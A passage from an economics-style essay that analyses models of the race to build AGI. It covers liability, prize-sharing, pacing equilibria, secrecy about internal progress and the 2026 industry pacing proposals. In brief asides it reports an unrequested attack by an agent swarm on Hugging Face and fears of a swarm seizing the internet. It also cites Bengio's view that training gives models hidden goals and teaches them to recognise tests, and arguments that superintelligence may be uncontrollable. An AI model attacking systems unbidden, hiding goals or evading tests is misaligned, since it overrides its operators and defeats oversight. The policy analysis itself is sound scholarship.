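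By the same formula, a developer that accepted that its system was the more dangerous one would wait until V reached 188. The more dangerous developer would therefore hold back if the two agreed on who was safer, but neither would if each thought its own system was safer. A safety method that one company keeps to itself could then lead that company to deploy sooner for conscientious reasons.

### Liability and prize-sharing

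Tan proposes two ways of raising the deployment threshold. The first is a liability, L, that does not cancel because only the leader pays it. With S = 0, the threshold becomes (I + hL) / (1 − h). Raising this to the social benchmark requires L = 2D, or 2000 in the example with h = 20%. A smaller liability of L = 500 would still double the threshold from 125 to 250.

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants the leader to put up the money before it deploys, for instance in an escrow account. The leader would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan concedes that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the scheme would work best for severe disasters that people survive.

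The formula does not quite fit this arrangement, because in the formula the leader pays only with probability h, while a developer that deployed without a certificate would certainly lose its deposit. A certain loss of 400 raises the threshold to 625, the same as a 20% chance of paying 2000. Tan's scheme may therefore be more affordable than the formula implies, provided somebody can certify that an AGI is safe.

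The second remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share has to be at least

S* = hD / (I + 2hD)

In the example this is 40%, at which point all three thresholds equal 625. If the follower received half, leading would have no advantage at any value of V, and nobody would deploy because only the leader pays I. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) had already studied such an agreement in a race like that of Armstrong and colleagues.

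Safety progress makes prize-sharing easier to agree on. At h = 10% the follower needs a third of the value, and at h = 5% it needs a quarter. With some sharing in place, safety progress can also eliminate the suicide region, which disappears once h falls to 1.25% if the follower gets 10% of the value. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model by adding an intermediary, which would arrange for laboratories to share computing and data and charge a fee to cover the extra risk from their faster progress. Faster safety learning can then eliminate the region in finite time, but only if the intermediary starts work before capabilities advance too quickly.

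Both of Tan's remedies reduce what a developer gains by being first. They would slow the race partly by making AGI a worse investment.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide their resources between safety and speed, a choice the rivals in Tan's model do not have. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger portion of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

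These firms race even at a negative expected value once the market exceeds a critical size, apparently measured in number of competitors. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that they do so because a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it had left the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's follower is in the same position.

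In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses once the industry passes the critical size. With few competitors, better-funded firms can spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk may fall. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A safety method that needs fewer researchers and less computing might act much like a larger budget, since firms could use the savings for other work. If so, it would reduce the risk in an industry with few firms but could intensify the race in a crowded one.

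In this model, how firms divide their resources depends on their incentives, which can change, even though the decision to race may hardly depend on danger. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation, because common rules relieve the pressure to give up safety. This could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it.

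### How far competition speeds development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three laboratories. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

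In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the future value of all of them. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. A laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, up from 33% if all three are level. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff.

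| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row contains the model's inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50%. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until three competing laboratories would choose that share. The other rows are the model's results, which show how far these imaginary laboratories would slow down under different incentives. They do not estimate how long a real takeoff would last or how dangerous it would be.

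The difference comes from how much another month of delay must reduce the danger for each laboratory to accept it. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, where one point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe while the total is small. Under a common rule, the industry discounts income that arrives a month later by 0.25%. That is all the delay costs it, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 points of hazard.

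A laboratory in a race that delays by a month loses that 0.25% and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. If it slows down alone, it also reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own system. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. This is 33 times the reduction that the common rule requires.

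The contest for the prize explains more or less of the gap depending on whether Gan removes it before or after making each laboratory count all the hazard its own research adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would achieve, or 91%. Its share falls to 39% when it is removed second, and the average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed.

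The contest also explains less of the gap when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the claim that it explains most of the gap depends on the high-risk scenario.

Gan also tests a requirement that every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety. The racing laboratories would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4.1%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

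Another of Gan's experiments is closer to a breakthrough in safety research. It makes each month of safety work 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. They finish about one month sooner, by Gan's formula for arrival dates. If safety work becomes twice as productive, they race at the maximum research share of 95% and finish in less than 15 months, with a 44% chance of catastrophe.

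These results fit the claim that safety progress cannot discourage developers. In the race, safety progress makes developers somewhat faster. Everyone still ends up safer, but by less than if developers had not sped up.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. When one laboratory adopts the research share that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral commitments, but in Gan's model the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and a little restraint by one laboratory can make the others speed up.

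### Why delay needs safety learning

In Gan's model, slowing down gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to systems that are already dangerous. Slowing down helps only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose a developer's current system carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and building its successor carries a 33% chance. If nobody learns anything about safety during a one-year pause, the pause adds a year of exposure and the total risk rises from 33% to about 41%. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by nearly two thirds, so the pause would reduce the total risk to about 20%.

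At the racing speed in Gan's model, one more month of delay removes 10.8 points of hazard through learning and adds 2.6 points through exposure. Without learning, delay would only add hazard, so laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Laboratories race at the maximum speed when safety research is twice as productive as in the main scenario, but they also do so when it is only three quarters as productive, because they then have too little to gain by waiting.

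The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on the rate of learning, which is an assumption. Gan chose a rate at which a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is what the AI Futures Project judged a strict system of safety cases could achieve. In Gan's model, half of the learning needs no computing set aside for safety. Tan goes further and makes all safety depend on waiting time. If researchers could learn the important lessons only by studying more capable systems, a pause would teach them much less.

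### Where the assumptions may fail

The winner may not take almost the entire prize. Tan assumes it would because an aligned AGI would let its owner dominate every field. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. It also argues that advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the running example, a follower's share of 30% raises the deployment threshold from 125 to 313, so two rivals with V = 300 would no longer race. Gan's results are similarly sensitive, with the takeoff period lasting 29 months instead of 18 if a head start counts for half as much.

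Commercial AI seems some distance from winner-takes-all, since customers can switch to a rival's later model, but that could change. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several advantages of moving first: a company can learn from its users' data, use its best model to build the next one, and keep customers who would have to retrain a personalised agent if they left.

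Both rivals would lose everything if humanity went extinct, but a lesser disaster would probably hurt the company responsible more, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the leader in Tan's example loses 1000 and the follower only 500, the deployment threshold doubles to 250. If the follower loses nothing, the threshold rises to 375 and the suicide region disappears. The cancellation effect is therefore strongest for the worst catastrophes and weak for ordinary accidents.

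Choi and colleagues study a case in which neither assumption holds. Two firms decide whether to deploy now or test further and perhaps deploy later. Moving first brings a larger market share but not the whole market, and a firm whose system causes a catastrophe pays for part of the harm. When the danger is fairly low, both may deploy earlier than would maximize their joint profit. When it is higher, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. When it is high enough, neither deploys early.

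In this model, danger does deter developers, so safety progress could have a large effect on them by turning a technology that neither firm dares to release into one that both rush to market. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which may be impossible with a misaligned AGI.

Tan's result also depends on what a rival does when a developer waits. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. When S = 0, the nuclear threshold has the same formula as the break-even threshold for AGI. The only difference is that a country that does not strike can expect peace, while a developer that waits can expect its rival to deploy.

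If the rival is not ready, waiting gives both sides more time for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose a developer's restraint would delay the first AGI long enough to reduce h from 20% to 15%. The developer's deployment threshold would then be 188 instead of 125, and a larger D would raise it further. Tan partly accepts this point, agreeing that a leader would weigh the danger properly if it could verify that its rival was far behind, but cautions that a rival that saw the leader close to finishing might rush to release an unsafe system. Tan also notes that restraint can be stable in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where developers choose before the race begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing, pacing or both can be stable, depending on the hazard.

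A different gap in Gan's model is that the laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. When the rule requires 25% of computing for safety, they spend the other 75% on capability research and serve no customers. A real company that did this would lose its revenue and probably alarm its investors. Gan also has to fix the amount of safety work outside the model, because a laboratory free to choose would shift computing to safety from customers, who bring it no revenue.

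Including revenue would make an all-out race more expensive, because chips used for research cannot serve paying customers. It might also make laboratories less willing to do safety work that customers do not notice. It is unclear which effect would be larger. A companion model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does account for customers, with a regulator limiting how much service they may lose while one laboratory does more safety research. In that model, taking computing from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. But the model has no rival laboratories, so it cannot show whether a company would give up those sales during a race.

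## The case that faster safety progress makes developers slow down

In the races that Tan and Gan describe, better safety methods leave developers moving at the same speed or make them faster. Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which faster safety progress slows firms down, even though the firms care only about profit. Their result depends largely on the assumptions that each firm can see what its rival is doing and change speed at any moment, and that there is a speed at which development carries no risk.

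### A threshold that moves

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that existing safety knowledge can handle. It rises at a speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a yearly chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This chance, called the hazard, stays the same or grows as that firm moves further beyond the threshold. The hazard comes from systems that already exist, so a firm that pauses beyond the threshold remains in danger until safety knowledge catches up.

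A firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g, each firm's profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, but no disaster can happen.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms' behaviour depends on the level of hazard. When the hazard is low, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. At levels in between, both are equilibria, and the firms may end up in either.

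### When pacing pays more than racing

The calculation is simplest if the hazard is the same at every distance beyond the threshold. Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold are then each worth the following multiple of their current yearly profit:

value if both race = 1 / [r + hazard − (α − β)]

value if both pace = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

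The hazard works like extra discounting, because next year's profits arrive only if no disaster comes first. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which happens when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. Pacing is worthwhile if the yearly danger it removes is at least as large as that lost growth. Where the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard" on the left-hand side, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one does.

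Suppose that the hazard is 0.03 a year, α − β is 0.1 and r is 0.15. Racing is then worth 1/0.08, or 12.5 times current profit. If g is 0.5, pacing is worth only 1/0.10, or 10 times current profit, because it gives up 5 percentage points of annual growth to avoid a 3% annual hazard. If faster safety progress raises g to 0.8, pacing gives up only 2 points of growth and is worth 1/0.07, or about 14.3 times current profit, which makes it the better choice. If the firms switch from racing to pacing, they develop a fifth more slowly, and each is worth 14% more.

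Pacing also makes the firms much safer. It removes a 3% annual risk of disaster, which would add up to 26% over ten years of racing.

This comparison covers only what the firms earn if they behave alike. To tell whether one firm would earn more by acting differently, we need separate values for α and β. The next table sets α at 0.2 and β at 0.1.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
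|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress slows the firms only when it moves them from racing to pacing. If they are already pacing, it speeds them up, because the threshold moves faster. With g at 0.7 they could pace at 70% of full speed, and with g at 0.9 they would pace at 90%. Faster safety progress raises the firms' value whether they were racing or already pacing.

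### Why firms may go on racing

At g = 0.8, both firms would prefer to slow down, but racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses growth at (1 − g)α, or 4% a year, because it gives up its own progress while its rival's continues. That loss is larger than the 3% danger it avoids. At g = 0.9 it loses only 2%, so a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Racing stops being an equilibrium once the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

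The loss that deters a firm from slowing down can be quite small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows down until the rival catches up, and then both race. Slowing down lowers the leader's value by about 1.5%. The leader would have gained if the rival had responded by slowing down too, but it can't make the rival do that just by slowing down itself.

Once firms have started pacing, they keep doing so because a rival would notice any departure. Suppose one firm starts to race at g = 0.8. Its rival sees this and races as well, so the first firm never builds a lead and ends up with about 12.5 instead of 14.3. This requires no contract or regulator, but the firms must expect restraint from each other.

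Faster safety progress rules out racing if the hazard is constant beyond the threshold, but not always if the hazard grows with distance. A constant hazard applies in full as soon as a firm passes the threshold, and when g is close to 1, the firm can avoid it entirely by slowing down slightly. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows steadily, a racing firm has less reason to slow down, because it pulls away from a fast-moving threshold so gradually that it faces little danger for years. With the profit figures above, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if each year's worth of full-speed development beyond the threshold adds one percentage point or less to the yearly hazard. If it adds less than half a point, the firms can't sustain pacing at all.

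When danger builds up in this way, the worst of it lies far in the future, so a less patient developer, with a higher discount rate, has more reason to race. A company that must repay large debts soon may behave like an impatient firm in the model, and faster safety progress would do less to slow it down.

Firms can also cooperate in ways that are not safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that in some cases, including the example with g = 0.8, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

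### A lower hazard has the opposite effect

A different kind of safety progress leaves the threshold unchanged but makes exceeding it less dangerous. In the example with g = 0.8, suppose researchers halve the hazard from 3% to 1.5% a year. Racing is now worth 1/0.065, or 15.4, compared with 14.3 for pacing, and the firms can no longer sustain restraint. Each firm's value rises by about 8%, and the chance of disaster over ten years rises from zero to 14%.

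Some results would move the threshold faster, such as quicker ways to find out whether a new model has dangerous goals, or automated research on how to correct them. Others seem mainly to reduce the hazard, such as better containment of a model that nobody fully understands, or stronger defences against engineered viruses. Many results would do some of both, and it may be hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

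The distinction helps reconcile this model with Gan's, in which even the common rule leaves the laboratories with some chance of catastrophe. Caution is worth more to firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can eliminate the danger, which real developers probably cannot do. If some danger remained at the threshold, pacing would be worth less than the formula implies, and safety would have to advance faster before firms chose pacing.

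### Firms that are already past the threshold

The worked example starts with both firms exactly on the threshold. Developers may already be past it, and would then have to wait for safety to catch up before they could pace. While they waited, their profits would not grow and the 3% hazard would continue.

At g = 0.8, two equally advanced firms would accept a wait of up to about 15 months, which is the wait they would face if they were one year of full-speed development ahead of safety. If they were further ahead of safety, they would race. At g = 0.9, they would accept a wait of about two years and seven months, because pacing would be worth more after the wait.

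The model does not include sudden breakthroughs, but its rules suggest how firms would respond to one. If the firms are racing 18 months ahead of the threshold and a discovery moves it forward by a year of development, they are then close enough to wait, so they stop for seven or eight months. If they had already been pacing, the same discovery would have put them a year below the threshold, and they would have raced in complete safety until they reached it again.

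### What rivals can hide

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, cause danger and become visible to the other firm. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the delay and keep its lead even after its rival notices and starts racing too.

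The amount of secrecy that pacing can survive depends on the speed of safety progress. In the running example, at g = 0.72, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and it breaks down if the delay exceeds about 11 months. At g = 0.8, it would survive a delay of nine years. Pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, but it fails even with a very short delay when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).

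Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff of the research organisation METR, inside each company. In their model, a better way to check what a rival has built can slow development without making any system safer.

### The cost of misalignment and the advantage of being first

A simpler model leads to a less favourable conclusion about safety progress. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, considers two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower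 country is first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misaligned systems, misuse or conflict between great powers.

When both hold back, each expects the average of A and B. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − x but brings the cost c on itself as well as its rival. Holding back is therefore stable if

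(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left-hand side is the first-mover advantage, weighted by how much accelerating raises the chance of gaining it. If it exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but mutual acceleration is too, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whether or not it also accelerates.

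Safety progress that reduces c can eliminate developers' restraint. In the next table, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16.

| Shared cost (c) | Each, if both hold back | A country that accelerates alone | Each, if both accelerate | Is restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | Yes |
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | No |
| 0 | 60 | 76 | 60 | No |

Whether safety progress raises or lowers the countries' payoffs depends on whether they were holding back beforehand. If they were holding back at c = 20, halving the danger would tempt both to accelerate, and each would end up with 50 instead of 60. The short argument that a developer can ignore an unhelpful safety method fails here because its rival will use the method. But if both countries were already accelerating, each would gain, going from 40 to 50.

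Safety research could also raise x by speeding up careful development. If x rises to 0.4, the left-hand side falls to 8, and restraint is stable even at c = 10. A smaller alignment tax reduces what developers lose by being careful, as a faster threshold does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evidence that AGI is more dangerous than people thought would also help by raising the c that both sides expect.

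Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any one round with probability p and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each commits to one programme until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < interim gain from restraint

The interim gain is what a country earns in a round when both countries hold back, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. With c = 10 and p = 0.8, the left-hand side is 1.5, so a country would hold back if its interim gain were more than 1.5 per round. This could happen if buyers preferred its more reliable systems. Market demand for safety could therefore lead countries to hold back when fear of catastrophe alone would not. The further away AGI seems, the more these ordinary profits affect the decision.

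The model simplifies by assuming that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and that c is no higher when both accelerate than when one does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that acceleration might also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the developer down, which would weaken the case for accelerating. Tan objects that a country already in a race has to assume its rival will keep going.

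An essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the same question in terms of the probability of doom. If winning the race with an aligned system is worth W, and doom would cost K, a side whose rival has stopped will also prefer to stop when the probability of doom is above

W / (W + K)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a 10% chance of doom. The essay uses this to answer the claim that deterrence works only if doom is much more likely than not. The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing.

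By the same formula, cutting the probability of doom from 15% to 5% would make restraint unstable. If losing is as bad as winning is good, two evenly matched sides that then raced would each expect a loss of 0.45W, whereas continuing to hold back would have left both at zero. A commenter replied that winning could be worth far more than the essay allows. For someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, for example, the probability of doom needed to justify stopping may be higher than any plausible estimate.

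### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, the largest developers said they wanted to slow down, which until then had been a theoretical option. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh list 1,386 signatories.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

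Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he thinks g was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large enough to make waiting worthwhile. This is the closest the public debate comes to claiming that safety progress is a reason to slow down, but it is one executive's judgement, and nobody has measured g.

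The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
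3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would do roughly what Fudenberg and Koh recommend, since rivals could learn sooner that a company had broken its word. To make this possible, the evaluators would have to tell outsiders how capable the company's unreleased models were, as well as whether it was following its own rules.

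In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

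OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before taking each further step. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable.

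Under a rule like this, faster safety progress would speed up development. The limit would serve as the moving threshold, and a company held back by it would have a strong commercial reason to fund the research that raised it. But alignment research alone might not be enough. Altman and Brockman warn that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

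A shared limit also needs a shared measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity could at best show how capable a model is. To know how far the model was beyond the threshold, developers would also need to measure how much capability their safety methods could handle, which perplexity does not do. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

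### Who would gain from a slower pace

Much of the opposition concerns the motives of the companies making these proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, first replied to Amodei in September that Anthropic was at the frontier and could slow down. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) quotes Sacks telling the company to stop pretending it needed anyone else's permission. After the November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain an industry end up protecting the companies already in it.

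Sacks's September reply leaves out the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. At g = 0.8 in the running example, a firm that slows alone gives up twice as much growth as it would if its rival slowed too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down can also lose its whole lead, because the follower races until it has caught up.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. A legal speed limit that bound everyone equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas voluntary pacing would not. People on both sides of politics share this suspicion. Writing in the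 left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The formula for the private return gives a rough estimate of what capture would be worth. In the starting case, if rules delayed the developer by a year but also kept out enough competitors to raise its share of the value from 30% to 36%, its return would still be 35%. A fairly small gain in market power could therefore make up for a year's delay.

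A plan that benefits the companies proposing it may still be a good plan. Fudenberg and Koh predict that firms will pace voluntarily only when pacing is at least as profitable as racing, so anyone who wants developers to slow down without being forced should hope that they profit from it. The rules' effects on smaller competitors and on the companies' own liability would be a better test of the plan. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the rules. Those terms would cost Anthropic something. But large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than new ones can.

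Saunders reports other objections from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who opposed a moratorium, warned about China, and said that companies were responsible for making their own products safe. If companies would pace on their own, as they do in part of Fudenberg and Koh's model, leaving safety to them might be enough. But many of the cases that favour pacing also allow racing, and Johnson's position does not help companies move from racing to pacing. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

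In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the stronger rules Anthropic is asking for but doubts the company's strategy. Amodei describes that strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate, so spreading them does not make up for the acceleration. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the company could set an example from second place.

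## Which safety results could lower the return

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress can slow firms down, but it also makes them more valuable. Safety progress would have to lower the return to refute the short argument, which can happen when a developer cannot ignore a safety result.

The table starts from the invented case with a return of 35% and changes one term of the formula at a time. The last column gives the value at which the project would break even.

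| Safety result | Change | Return | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger reduces the permitted uses | u falls from 0.5 to 0.35 | −5.5% | u = 0.37 |
| Safer substitutes take part of the market | V falls from 1000 to 700 | −5.5% | V = 741 |
| Enforceable rules require more safety spending | t rises from 20 to 60 | −3.6% | t = 55 |

The arithmetic shows only that the return could fall. Defenders of the short argument have a reply in each case.

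### Evidence that a system is dangerous

Suppose researchers publish an experiment in which a developer's model pursues goals nobody gave it. Even if the developer ignores the experiment, governments bar the model from hospitals and power grids, and some customers leave. If permitted uses fall to 0.35, the expected payoff drops from 135 to 94.5 and the project loses money.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to pay for such experiments. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the experiments should be simple enough for the public to understand. The evidence might not have to be conclusive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is. If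 governments applied that principle to AGI, u could fall before anyone had a good estimate of h.

The usual reply is that evidence of a fault also shows the developer what to fix. In the invented case, a repair that restored the lost uses would be worth up to 40.5. If it cost 10, the return would recover to about 23%, which is lower than before the experiment but not a loss.

Some faults may be expensive to repair. Bengio thinks that current training methods inevitably give models hidden goals, because the models learn to imitate people and then to win their approval. He describes attempts to remove these goals as a cat-and-mouse game that gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. If he is right, the developer may have to train a new model in a different way. If that cost 80, as much as the original system, the developer would do better to accept the smaller market than to pay for the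 repair.

The control problem may also have no solution. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The comparison rests partly on Ashby's law, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways to vary. Aguirre concedes that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than pure mathematics. But a convincing proof would be a major safety result, and it would show investors that no amount of research could make the most powerful systems controllable. The proof might not apply to an AGI that only matched human experts.

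Evidence can also correct a mistaken estimate of the return. If the chance of catastrophe was 40% all along, the project's return was already minus 10%, and the evidence lets investors who have not yet paid avoid a bad investment. A developer that has already spent its 100 will still release the system, because an expected payoff of 90 is better than nothing. Evidence of danger is therefore most likely to stop a project early, when researchers have the least to test.

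### Safer substitutes

An AGI developer could also lose customers to a safer kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues propose one called Scientist AI, which would develop theories about the world and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Unlike the agents that most leading companies are building, it would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to choose experiments or look for new medicines, but people would decide what to do with its answers.

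Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system should conclude that they hold a false belief. Training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world, so the system would have no reason to manipulate anyone. LawZero has published a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

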